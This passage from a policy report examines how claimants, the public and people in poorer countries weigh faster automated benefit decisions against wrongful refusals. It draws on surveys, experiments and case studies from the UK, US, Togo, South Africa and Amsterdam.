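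The guesses also help address a flaw in the comparison between the groups. In the American experiment, claimants answering for themselves read "You are applying for a social benefit", while non-claimants read that someone else in their city was applying. This difference could explain some of the 5.9-point gap, since people may be more relaxed about a stranger's application. But non-claimants who took the claimant's position read the same wording as claimants. They were still 6.4 points more willing than claimants, and the equivalent gap in the UK was 4.2 points, so the wording can't explain everything.

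### The offer of an appeal

Some participants in the UK experiment were told that claimants could appeal to a public servant against the AI's decision. They believed this, but their preferences did not change significantly. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a summary from the organisation whose institute led the research, adds that the information slightly increased trust.

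This appears to contradict Horvath and colleagues, who found that removing the right of appeal made people much less likely to choose a system, but the tasks differed. Their participants compared systems with and without an appeal side by side, whereas each participant in the UK experiment saw only one version and compared an AI with a human. A right of appeal may lead people to prefer one automated system over another without making it as attractive as a caseworker.

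The offer also gave little detail. A claimant who can't pay this month's rent would want to know how long an appeal takes and whether any money arrives in the meantime. An agency shouldn't expect the promise of an appeal to a human to win claimants over, but they still need that protection.

### How far to trust the exchange rates

#### Modest gaps and a narrow sample

A gap of 5.9 or 5.7 points is small compared with how much individuals differ. If we picked one claimant and one non-claimant at random, the claimant would be the less willing of the two only about 55% of the time. Dong and colleagues also looked for distinct types of people in the answers, ignoring who claimed benefits, and found no clear set. Claimants evidently hold a range of views, and many are happier with AI than the average taxpayer.

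All the participants came from Prolific, an online panel, and signed up for a study called "Artificial Intelligence in Social Welfare". Such panels usually underrepresent some groups, and the title may also have put off claimants who want to avoid AI. If it did, the true gap could be larger than 5.9 points.

#### Weeks and percentages

The exchange rates of 2.4 and 5 are similar once they are adjusted for the original waiting time. One week was 12.5% of the eight-week American wait, so participants there accepted about 0.19% more wrongful refusals for each 1% cut from the wait (2.4 / 12.5). In the UK, one week was 25% of the wait, which gives 0.2% (5 / 25). The third experiment also gave 0.2%. People may have been judging the share of the wait that the AI removed rather than the number of weeks. If so, an agency can't use a rate per week from a service with a different waiting time.

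The increase in errors in the first two experiments could be in percentage points or relative. The paper reports its results in percentage points, while the Max Planck Society's summary describes a "5 to 30 percent higher risk", which sounds relative. We don't know which meaning participants had in mind.

The third experiment avoided the problem by giving the totals, explaining for example that a 10% higher chance meant 33% wrongful refusals instead of 30%. Five working days are 12.5% of the 40-day wait, so we can convert its results into percentage points per week:

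claimants: 12.5 × 0.2% × 30 = 0.75 points per week

non-claimants: 12.5 × 0.3% × 30 = about 1.1 points per week

These rates are far below 2.4 and 5, and the difference could decide whether a system goes ahead. In the invented example of 100,000 applicants, the system is acceptable only to people with an exchange rate of at least 1.17. Someone with a rate of 2.4 would easily accept it, a claimant with a rate of 0.75 would reject it, and a non-claimant with a rate of 1.1 would narrowly reject it.

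The lower rates aren't necessarily the right ones. They come from choices between two AI programs, so they don't show whether people would prefer a caseworker to both. The researchers also assumed that public servants wrongly refuse 30% of applicants, a figure they chose to match what the public tends to believe. People might weigh an extra error differently if the starting rate were 5%. An agency therefore needs to repeat the experiment with its own waiting times and error rates.

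### Speed and errors without AI

Some of claimants' caution may have nothing to do with AI. In March 2025, Tomlinson, Halliday and colleagues surveyed 2,093 current or former Universal Credit claimants for *Trade-offs in Bureaucratic Justice in Universal Credit* (2025). In a question that didn't mention AI, participants imagined reporting a change in their circumstances. One process would answer within 24 hours, with a moderate chance of a payment error, and the other would take a month, with a very low chance of one.

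| Group | Fast, more errors | Slow, fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44% | 56% |
| Health problem or disability limits daily life a lot | 38% | 62% |
| Limits it a little | 41% | 59% |
| Doesn't limit it | 48% | 52% |
| White | 42% | 58% |
| Ethnic minority | 51% | 49% |
| Women | 41% | 59% |
| Men | 47% | 53% |

The differences between men and women, between white and ethnic minority claimants, and between people with severe limitations and those with none remained after the researchers controlled for the other characteristics. A sample with a different mix of claimants could therefore have split almost evenly or almost two to one. An agency that consults "claimants" as one group could miss that disabled claimants, who may find it harder to get a mistake corrected, are the most cautious about errors.

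This survey supports the finding that many claimants would rather wait than risk a mistake. It can't show that they are more cautious than other people, because everyone surveyed had claimed benefits. The waiting times were also extreme, and participants could interpret a "moderate" risk of error differently. If they took "moderate" to mean 10% and "very low" to mean 1%, the fast process added nine percentage points of risk to save roughly four weeks, or a little over two points per week. If they took "moderate" to mean 30%, it added about seven points per week. Two people willing to accept the same extra risk for each week saved could therefore have chosen differently.

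The question was about an error in a payment, which could be too high, too low or missing. Such an error is usually less serious than refusing someone's whole claim. YouGov, which ran the survey, weighted the answers to match British adults in general, not Universal Credit claimants, so the 56% is only a rough guide to what claimants as a whole prefer.

#### Wanting someone to make an exception

Tomlinson and colleagues also described Sarah, an imaginary claimant who misses an appointment and explains her situation. Her adviser can cut her benefit, as the rule requires for everyone, or use discretion and let her off, even though other people in similar circumstances have lost money. Respondents chose discretion by 68% to 32%, a much clearer result than the one on speed. Among people whose health problem or disability severely limited their daily lives, 77% chose it.

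This may be one thing the non-claimants in Dong and colleagues' study failed to recognise. An automated system normally applies its rules the same way to everyone, so a claimant who hopes for an exception could object to it even if it were faster and more accurate than a caseworker. Sarah's story can't show whether participants valued discretion itself, because discretion worked in her favour. Some participants may have just wanted her to keep her money, and would feel differently about a caseworker who used discretion to refuse someone.

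### People on low incomes

Surveys of people on low incomes include some people whom studies of claimants miss, such as those who are entitled to a benefit but don't claim it. For its 2025 report *How do people feel about AI?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, to survey 3,513 people. They recruited extra people on low incomes, 1,319 in total, whose household income was no more than £1,500 a month, adjusted for household size.

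The sample is better than Prolific's for this purpose. NatCen, which did the fieldwork, reports in *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* that the participants came from a randomly recruited panel. Of those invited, 62% took part, and 222 answered by telephone. Even so, the Ada Lovelace Institute thinks the survey probably underrepresents people with few digital skills.

Only 18% of participants had heard of AI systems that assess eligibility for benefits. Once they knew about them, 47% thought such systems beneficial and 59% found them concerning. In the survey's previous round, two years earlier, 44% were concerned, although the two samples weren't fully comparable. The most common worries, each chosen by 60%, were that staff would rely too much on the technology and that it would not account for individual differences. Just over half expected AI to be faster than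 welfare officers, but only 23% expected it to be more accurate.

Among people on low incomes, 68% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, compared with 63% of the public. They were also more likely to think that concerns outweighed benefits for most of the eight uses of AI in the survey. That remained true after the researchers accounted for age, sex, education, ethnicity, digital skills and whether people had heard of the technology.

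The pattern extends beyond the UK. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports on a 2025 survey about six things that government use of AI might achieve, including lower costs, fair treatment and human oversight. On average across OECD countries, 35% of people were not confident that it would achieve any of them. The figure was 37% among people who felt financially insecure, 40% among those who thought they might face discrimination, and 42% among people with less education, compared with 28% among the highly educated.

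Financial insecurity thus makes only a small difference to outright scepticism, at least compared with the average. It makes a larger difference to high confidence. Among financially insecure people, 19% were confident in five or six of the outcomes, nine percentage points lower than among people without such worries.

Neither survey measures risk tolerance, because respondents did not choose between a faster decision and a more accurate one. An earlier OECD survey covered benefits more directly. In it, 40% of people thought using AI to help process and approve applications was good for users, a quarter thought it was not, and 30% were uncertain (OECD, 2025). Many people would presumably need to hear about waiting times and errors before forming a view.

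### Income, claiming or distrust

Claimants tend to be poorer than non-claimants, and people who feel financially insecure tend to trust government less. So claimants' reluctance in Dong and colleagues' experiments could come from having little money, having dealt with a benefits agency, or distrusting government in general.

Income alone could produce a gap of this size between claimants and non-claimants. Suppose 70% of claimants and 20% of non-claimants are on low incomes, and that a low income makes people 12 points less willing to let AI decide, whether they claim or not. Claimants would then be six points less willing on average (12 × (0.7 − 0.2)), even though claiming itself made no difference. The Ada Lovelace survey makes an effect of income plausible, but its analysis didn't include whether people claimed benefits or trusted the government, so it can't rule out the other two explanations.

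Some of the apparent effect of low income may be due to unfamiliarity with AI. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) cites US Census figures showing that 77% of adults in households earning at least $150,000 had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 42% in households earning under $25,000. In the OECD survey, people who felt able to explain AI were confident in 0.74 more of the six outcomes, on average, than people who didn't know what it was, after allowing for other differences. Having a degree or similar qualification added only 0.12.

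But unfamiliarity probably doesn't fully explain the effect of low income in the UK, because the effect persisted among people with similar digital skills and awareness. For most uses of AI, British graduates were also less likely than non-graduates to think the benefits outweighed the concerns, which suggests that knowing more about technology doesn't always make people more relaxed about it.

There is good evidence that distrust matters, but less that it explains why claimants differ from non-claimants. The OECD found that confidence in the government's ability to regulate new technology was associated with 0.75 more positive expectations, a larger difference than for any personal characteristic. In the UK experiment, Dong and colleagues asked after each combination whether the government's use of that AI program would change people's trust in the government. People who disliked a program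 more also tended to expect a greater loss of trust, with a correlation of 0.77 among claimants and 0.84 among non-claimants. But this was trust they expected to lose because of the AI, so to test whether distrust causes the reluctance, researchers would need to measure trust before describing the system.

An agency should respond differently to each explanation. If the cause is low income, the agency can survey poor people in general to learn something about entitled people who never applied, whom it cannot contact. If the cause is experience of claiming, only claimants and former claimants can describe it, and the agency should find out which experiences put them off. If the cause is distrust, figures from an independent source might change some claimants' minds.

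A survey could distinguish these by recruiting claimants and non-claimants at the same income levels, asking about trust first, and then offering everyone the same choice between waiting and wrongful refusals. The Max Planck Society says its researchers are now working with Denmark's national statistics office to reach vulnerable groups there. If they can link people's answers to official records of income and benefits, they will not have to rely on participants to say whether they claim benefits, and they could include people whose claims the authorities refused.

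## What people in poorer countries accept

Within rich countries, people on low incomes tend to be warier of AI than other people. In surveys that compare countries, however, people in poorer countries report more trust in AI than people in richer ones. These surveys are weak evidence that a government or foreign funder can give AI systems more autonomy in poorer countries. A stronger argument is that people may reasonably accept a risky system if they would otherwise get something worse, or nothing.

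### Trust in AI across countries

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They ran the survey online between November 2024 and January 2025, and classified countries as advanced or emerging economies using the International Monetary Fund's categories.

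| | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | 57% | 39% |
| Accept the use of AI | 84% | 65% |
| Use AI regularly | 80% | 58% |
| Have had some training in AI | 50% | 32% |

The 17 emerging economies include India and Nigeria, but also wealthy countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. None is a low-income country such as Togo.

The survey also missed many poor people in the countries it covered. The samples generally matched each population on age, gender and region, but 51% of all participants had been to university and only 15% reported a low income. Graduates and people on higher incomes trusted AI more, so over-representing them inflates the result. Suppose 70% of a country's graduates trust AI, compared with 45% of everyone else. If graduates make up 60% of the sample but only 20% of adults, the survey will put trust in AI at 60%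 when the true figure is 50%.

Participants answered questions about chatbots and similar tools, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring, or AI in general. Nobody asked them about benefits or told them how often a system made mistakes, so their answers don't show how many mistakes they would accept in return for a given benefit.

### Why people might be more optimistic

People in poorer countries may be more willing to use AI because their existing services are worse. Someone who has waited months for an official to open a file may expect a computer to do better. Their trust in AI would then reflect a low opinion of the alternative rather than a high tolerance for error. Researchers could test this by describing the same human-run office to people in rich and poor countries, one that takes eight weeks and wrongly refuses 10% of applicants. If the gap in willingness to use AI shrank, differences in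 services would explain part of the gap.

People in poorer countries may also have seen fewer failures. Participants in emerging economies used AI more than others did, but using a chatbot is a different experience from losing a benefit because of a computer's mistake. In Brazil, the share of people worried about AI rose from half in 2022 to 75% in 2024, while the share who thought its benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71% to 44%. A limit based on Brazilian attitudes in 2022 would soon have been out of date. But trust fell in most of the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, including rich ones, so Brazil's experience doesn't prove that optimism fades as poorer countries catch up. A better test would follow people in several regions as a benefits system reached one region after another.

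Age is a weaker explanation for the gap between the two groups of countries. Younger people trust AI more, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education. That adjustment can't account for people who never join online panels, since a farmer without a phone may think differently from a panel member of the same age and schooling.

Trust in institutions may matter more. Confidence in the organisations that use AI, and in existing laws and safeguards, predicted trust in AI more strongly than the other factors in the researchers' model. People in emerging economies were also more likely to think current safeguards adequate. An experiment could test this by describing the same system as run by a ministry, a local charity or a foreign company. If people's willingness to accept the system depended heavily on who ran it, an agency with a poor record couldn't rely on national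 averages. In countries where criticising the government is risky, some people may report more confidence than they feel.

### Emergency cash in Togo

Togo launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020, when lockdowns had stopped many people from working. The programme first paid informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, using the occupations listed in the voter register to identify them. By March 2021 it had paid 819,972 people, 63% of them women (Debenedetti 2021, *Togo’s Novissi Cash Transfer*).

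The government then wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. It had no register of household incomes and no time to build one. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the method they developed for it:

1. Satellite images supplied estimates of each canton's wealth.
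2. A telephone survey measured the poverty of several thousand mobile phone users.
3. A machine learning model learned which patterns of phone use went with poverty, then gave other phone users a poverty score.
4. People applied from a basic phone, using their voter ID, and the system accepted those with low enough scores.

*Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (Kahn, Pere and colleagues, 2024) explains that successful applicants received mobile money immediately, and the others learned by text message that they weren't eligible at that time. No caseworker judged how poor each applicant was.

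#### What the phone method was compared with

The programme could afford to pay 29% of people in the eligible areas, so Aiken and colleagues calculated what share of the poorest 29% each method would miss, both in the rural programme and in a hypothetical national one. A proxy means test, the last method in the table, estimates a household's living standard from things a surveyor can check, such as its size, roof and possessions.

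| Method | Poorest people missed, rural programme | Poorest people missed, national simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Paying people in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Paying people in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Paying informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Paying the poorest occupations first | 59% | 48% |
| Choosing at random | 70% | 71% |
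| Proxy means test | No data | 37% |

The phone method still missed more than half of the poorest people, but in the rural programme it missed fewer than any other method Togo could have used. GiveDirectly, the charity that funded the rural payments, estimates that 4,000 to 8,000 more people received aid as a result. Since the budget was fixed, this presumably means more of the money went to poor people instead of better-off ones.

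These errors aren't quite wrongful refusals, because Novissi never promised money to everyone in the poorest 29%, and a person the model missed had no legal entitlement to it. The measurement is also rough, because the rural comparison used a poverty estimate that captured only about 48% of the variation in consumption. And the researchers were evaluating their own method, though they also published results that favoured other methods.

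#### Who never reached the algorithm

Many people without phones missed out before the model could assess them. In rural areas, 71% of men but only 33% of women owned a phone in 2018–19. Among households with phones, the only ones checked, the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. A fairness audit of an algorithm can therefore show no bias against women even when far fewer women than men can apply.

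Only about 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register. Of those, 72% succeeded, after an average of four attempts. The model identified 61% of the poorest people who had a voter ID and registered. If poor people tried to register and succeeded as often as everyone else, about 18% of poor voters got the money (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.61). The true share was probably lower, because 27% of registrations came from SIM cards with no recent usage records, which the model couldn't score.

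Even a perfect model would have raised the figure only to about 29 in 100. Doubling the number of people who tried to register would have helped more, provided there was money to pay them. An agency that checks only whether the algorithm is accurate enough would overlook most of the people this programme missed.

The model also needed recent data. When Aiken and colleagues tested it with data roughly 18 months out of date, the share of payments going to the poorest people fell by 10 to 14%, which nearly eliminated its advantage over paying by area.

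### Why the available alternative matters

The earlier test for accepting a system compared the time it saves with the errors it adds. In rural Togo, the phone method missed a smaller share of the poorest people than paying by prefecture did, by eight percentage points, so it passes the error part of the test even for someone who would accept no extra errors.

The refusal line is harder to apply. Someone who thinks no system should miss more than 20% of the people it is meant to help would have to reject the phone method and every other method in the table, which would leave no programme. A refusal line makes sense as a veto when people can fall back on a better service. When they can't, it is more useful to treat the line as a target and base the limit on how the system compares with the best real alternative.

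This argument is easy to abuse, because whoever chooses the alternatives can make almost any system look good. One alternative was to split the US$4 million budget equally among all 154,238 registrants, which would have given each about $26. Paying only 29% of them would have given each recipient about $89. Aiken and colleagues calculated that well-designed targeting does more good than universal payments, using a formula in which an extra dollar for someone living on $1 a day counts eight times as much as one for someone living on $2. That weight is a value judgment, which the researchers took from earlier work rather than from asking people in Togo.

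The alternatives also change over time. Togo couldn't have surveyed every household in the middle of a pandemic, but a government that still has no register several years later is partly responsible for lacking a better option. Even so, surveys cost money that could go to recipients. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for finding the poorest 21% of households in part of Bangladesh. A proxy means test found 52% of them, phone records 32%, and meetings at which residents ranked their neighbours 26%. After accounting for survey costs, the paper estimates that phone records would do the most good in up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, mainly those with small budgets per household screened.

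### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It now pays 370 rand a month, about US$23. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026) that under regulations from April 2022, people could apply only online. A system checked their bank accounts and government databases, and in many cases its decision was final.

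One of the checks treated any bank deposit as a sign of income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for somebody else. If a man sent his unemployed sister 800 rand to buy school shoes for his children, the system could count it as her income and refuse her the grant. She would have to appeal online too.

Gaffley reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, while the government estimated that 18.3 million people were in the target group. That fall doesn't measure wrongful refusals, because the regulations also determined who qualified. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, which challenged the regulations in court, put the database error rate at 33% and said 99% of appeals failed. These figures come from one side of the lawsuit, and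 a 99% failure rate could mean either that nearly all the first decisions were right or that appeals repeated the same faulty checks. An independent review of a few hundred refused applications would help show which.

#### The court case

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, gradually increase the grant and raise the income threshold in line with living costs. *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (Roberts, 2026) quotes the judge, Leonard Twala, as attributing an "ulterior purpose" to the system's design.

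The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, judges questioned whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online, and the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to 139 billion rand a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The finance minister argued that the state couldn't afford to do more (Nemakonde, 2026, *Sassa SRD grant*). As of 25 November, the Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled, about 8 million people were receiving the grant, and the government had extended it until March 2028 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

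Much of the Treasury's figure of 139 billion rand probably comes from a larger grant and a higher income threshold, not from correcting mistakes in the vetting. Paying 8 million people 370 rand a month costs about 36 billion rand a year, and paying all 18.3 million people in the government's original estimate would cost about 81 billion. A government short of money would do better to openly set a lower grant or stricter rules than to tolerate wrongful refusals, which save money by denying it to people who qualify.

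The argument that the available alternative is worse is also weaker in South Africa than in Togo. Novissi's rural payments were a new, short-term programme, and without them many recipients would probably have got nothing. South Africa's grant is in its seventh year, and the High Court evidently thought the state could take applications in person. The current system should therefore be compared with the same grant plus a counter where applicants can explain a bank deposit.

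### What recipients say

Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, argue that without human review the South African system fails to account for informal livelihoods. Advocates like them can show how a system fails, but not how many errors recipients would accept in exchange for faster payment. People who got the grant quickly have little reason to join a lawsuit, and those the system serves worst may never meet a campaigner.

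Some direct evidence comes from Togo, where Kahn and colleagues interviewed 32 people in three rural villages about data privacy in 2023. Fifteen had received Novissi payments, 13 had registered without receiving any, and none had gone beyond middle school, so they were the kind of people online panels miss. The researchers read 13 of the 32 a story in which the government used phone records to find the poorest people and give them money. All 13 accepted this as long as the results were accurate, but all rejected using the same records to force poor people to work.

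Most villagers who worried about privacy worried about people nearby. They feared that neighbours would envy or shame them, or that a spouse would take their money. One exception was a man who objected that a person with a phone "has nowhere to hide". Privacy specialists, by contrast, tend to worry about surveillance by governments and companies. A limit written only by specialists might restrict what the ministry can see but not stop a payment message from appearing on a phone that a whole family shares.

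Ten of the 13 also pointed out ways phone records could mislead. One woman, who had no technical training, explained that the money in someone's mobile account may belong to somebody else. South Africa's bank checks could lead to the same mistake.

These interviews can't settle how much error is acceptable. The sample was tiny, village committees helped recruit it, and many participants at first thought the researchers worked for Novissi, which may have made them more positive about government aid. Even someone who accepts a system "if it is accurate" might not consider one that misses 53% of the poorest people accurate enough.

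At the neighbourhood meetings in Bangladesh, residents were more likely than the phone method or the proxy means test to choose widows and widowers. They may have known about hardships that surveys miss, or thought widowed people deserved help even if others consumed less. In either case, some of the choices the researchers counted as errors may have reflected disagreement about whom the money was for. An agency needs to agree with local people on who should get the money before it can measure how often a system makes mistakes.

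### Whether a limit can be carried over

Foreign funders already reuse the Togolese method. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, a summary from a research network that studies poverty programmes, describes a 2025 pilot in Malawi that cut the delivery time for aid from nine months to three and a half. Suppose phone records and a household survey would each miss the same share of people there as in Bangladesh, 68% for phone records and 48% for the survey. A funder who chose phone records would deliver aid about five and a half months sooner, but the share of people missed would be 20 percentage points higher.

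The funder might use the rate from Dong and colleagues' first American experiment, in which people accepted 2.4 points of error for each week saved. At that rate, saving 24 weeks would justify about 57 points of error, which would clearly favor phone records. But those participants were imagining an eight-week wait, so their answers also equal 0.19 points for each 1% cut in the wait. The Malawian pilot cut the wait by 61%, which would justify only about 12 points, too few to choose phone records. The same American answers therefore support opposite decisions, and neither calculation accounts for what hunger does to a Malawian family during those 24 weeks.

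A rule, like a numerical value, can suit one country and be wrong for another. If a rich country's ban on automated refusals had applied in Togo, it might have prevented thousands of people from getting emergency cash, because there were no caseworkers to take over. It would be just as unreasonable to apply the level of error accepted in Novissi to a permanent grant in a country with working benefit offices. Software can also bring one country's limit into another unnoticed, since a vendor's default cut-off for refusing a claim implies some value of *β*, the harm of a wrongful refusal compared with a wrongful payment.

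A foreign funder, like a taxpayer, can reasonably decide how much to give and how much may go to people who aren't poor, but it has a much weaker claim to decide how long people should wait in exchange for a lower risk of being missed.

The method can be carried over, which means measuring the errors of every realistic option, counting the people who never apply, and asking local people about the trade-off. The questions will need some adaptation. Kahn and colleagues found that villagers struggled with abstract questions about phone data, but could discuss it in detail once they had picture cards and short stories read aloud in their own language. Similar cards and stories could present a choice between aid that is paid this month but misses 68 of the 100 poorest families and aid that is paid after the harvest but misses 48.

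## Consulting affected people through panels and councils

In a consultation, people hear evidence, question officials and put forward their own ideas, whereas a survey can offer them only the choices its designers thought of. Someone asked in a survey how many extra wrongful refusals they would accept for a faster decision cannot reply that the real problem is the application form. A citizens' panel or jury brings members of the public together for a few days to study one question, while a standing council of claimants and their organisations advises an agency for years.

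Consultation gives people time to learn about a system before they judge it. This matters for AI that assesses eligibility for benefits, which few people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey had heard of. Participants also explain their answers, which helps an agency judge whether those answers would apply to a different system.

Affected people may ask for something nobody had listed. Kersing (2026) quotes Ceylan, a Dutch welfare recipient who wants to see everything the municipality knows about her case, including officials' notes. Participants in the experiments on waiting times and wrongful refusals had no way to make that demand.

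A panel can also reject the whole project, whereas participants in one of Dong and colleagues' experiments had to pick one of two AI programs. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) criticises American state leaders for working out how to use AI before asking whether to use it.

### Choosing who takes part

Panel members can be chosen by lot. In early 2024 Belgium sent out 16,000 invitations and selected 60 people at random for a panel on AI, according to Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens’ panel on artificial intelligence* (2024). Since 2022, Belgian federal rules have allowed organisers to draw names from the national register (Den Dooven, 2024). Random selection makes it hard for an agency to fill a panel with its supporters, but it brings in few benefit claimants. If one adult in 20 receives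 a benefit, a random panel of 60 would include about three recipients, and a random jury of 18 would have a 40% chance of including none.

An agency can fix this by recruiting affected people in a higher proportion than their share of the population. It could draw half the jury by lot from its claimant records, and ask advice charities to find people who were entitled but never applied. It should then report claimants' votes separately, because the combined total would no longer represent the public. Claimants might also meet alone first, since non-claimants tend to misjudge what claimants want.

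Organised representatives have experience that a randomly selected panel lacks. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of Amsterdam's Participation Council, helped found a group for women on welfare in the late 1970s. An official would find it harder to mislead her about a system than to mislead a panellist who had just learned of it. But campaigners may be more hostile to AI than the people they speak for, and claimants in Dong and colleagues' experiments held a wide range of views. A council's objection therefore doesn't show how many claimants share it.

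#### Pay and access

Taking part takes time, and people with little money may have the least to spare. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers of two citizens' juries in the UK in 2019 paid each juror £500 for five days plus £25 for expenses. Amsterdam pays the members of its current claimants' council only a capped allowance for expenses, though they may serve for three years or more. An agency that pays claimants properly should also make sure the money doesn't reduce their benefits.

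Even a well-paid jury will miss people who can't leave a child or a sick relative for five days. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* describes a less demanding method, in which interviewers went to parks and community centres to talk to residents about the city's algorithms. These conversations reach people who would never apply to join a panel, but they leave little time to study a difficult trade-off.

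#### Evidence and influence

Whoever chooses the witnesses can influence a jury's answer. For the 2019 juries, a social enterprise recruited the jurors and witnesses, and three independent people checked all the materials for bias. A jury on benefits would need at least the error rates and waiting times for both the system and caseworkers, and evidence from someone the system had wrongly refused benefits.

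Participants also need to know how the agency will use their answer. Most consultations are advisory. An agency could give claimants a veto instead, but it would have to justify letting one group's risk tolerance override everyone else's. At a minimum, it can say beforehand which decisions are still open and promise written reasons if it rejects the advice.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to select social assistance applications for investigation. Journalists obtained the model and interviewed its builders and critics for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

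Until then, caseworkers had screened every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit homes unannounced. Investigations could delay payments, and more than half found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It estimated that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

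The system had little autonomy. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would decide the claim.

#### The work on fairness

The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace, and left out gender and nationality. The final version used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits.

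The model didn't use nationality but still treated nationalities unequally, and there were several ways to measure the difference. These figures for the original model come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical audit by Lighthouse Reports, one of the news organisations involved.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
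| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. When the true rate of problems differs between groups, no realistic model can equalise all these measures. The city chose to equalise the share of flags that were wrong, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was a value judgment, and people who had been through an investigation could have helped make it.

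To reduce the bias, the team gave some past cases more weight than others in training. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western nationals at almost the same rate. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The team had also found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

#### The Participation Council's objections

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates. City staff presented Smart Check to it in late 2021, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, lists three objections: variables such as age were discriminatory, the use of personal data was disproportionate, and the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

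The team responded by removing age and some other variables and taking more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, but it kept developing the system. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had approved the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion in that group".

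The council's second objection was to the scale of the search. It pointed out that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so 97 of every 100 people whose data the model analysed would have committed no fraud. The team was working to spread the model's mistakes more evenly, but neither removing bias nor achieving perfect accuracy would change that proportion.

#### The pilot and the decision to stop

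In spring and summer 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

Openresearch.amsterdam says the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was barely better at finding applications that deserved one. The auditors thought the city could have fixed the excess investigations by raising the score at which the model flagged someone, but that the new bias was harder to explain.

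The pilot was also too small to show whether the system was biased. If it had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 5% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean it wrongly flagged 49 women and 40 men. That gap of nine people could easily be chance. De Koning wanted about another year of testing.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the project because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, had also recommended stopping that month. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

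So the city stopped the pilot because the results were disappointing, about 20 months after the people it had consulted told it to stop. If the pilot had gone well, the city might have continued over their objections. Smart Check therefore doesn't show whether a city would give up a system that worked but that claimants rejected.

Stopping also left the caseworkers' bias in place. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called returning to the old process "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet replied that the council had always said that process was discriminatory too. Her answer suggests that rejecting an algorithm doesn't mean accepting the current system. A consultation should therefore ask about the algorithm, the current system and other options, such as De Zwart's proposal for an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but don't apply.

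### Juries that faced a trade-off

The two UK juries held in 2019 considered whether AI should explain its decisions even if that makes it less accurate. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, commissioned them with a research centre funded by the National Institute for Health Research. Eighteen people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry chose between three imaginary systems in each of four scenarios. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert, B gave a partial explanation and matched the expert, and C gave no explanation but was more accurate than the expert.

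| Scenario | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
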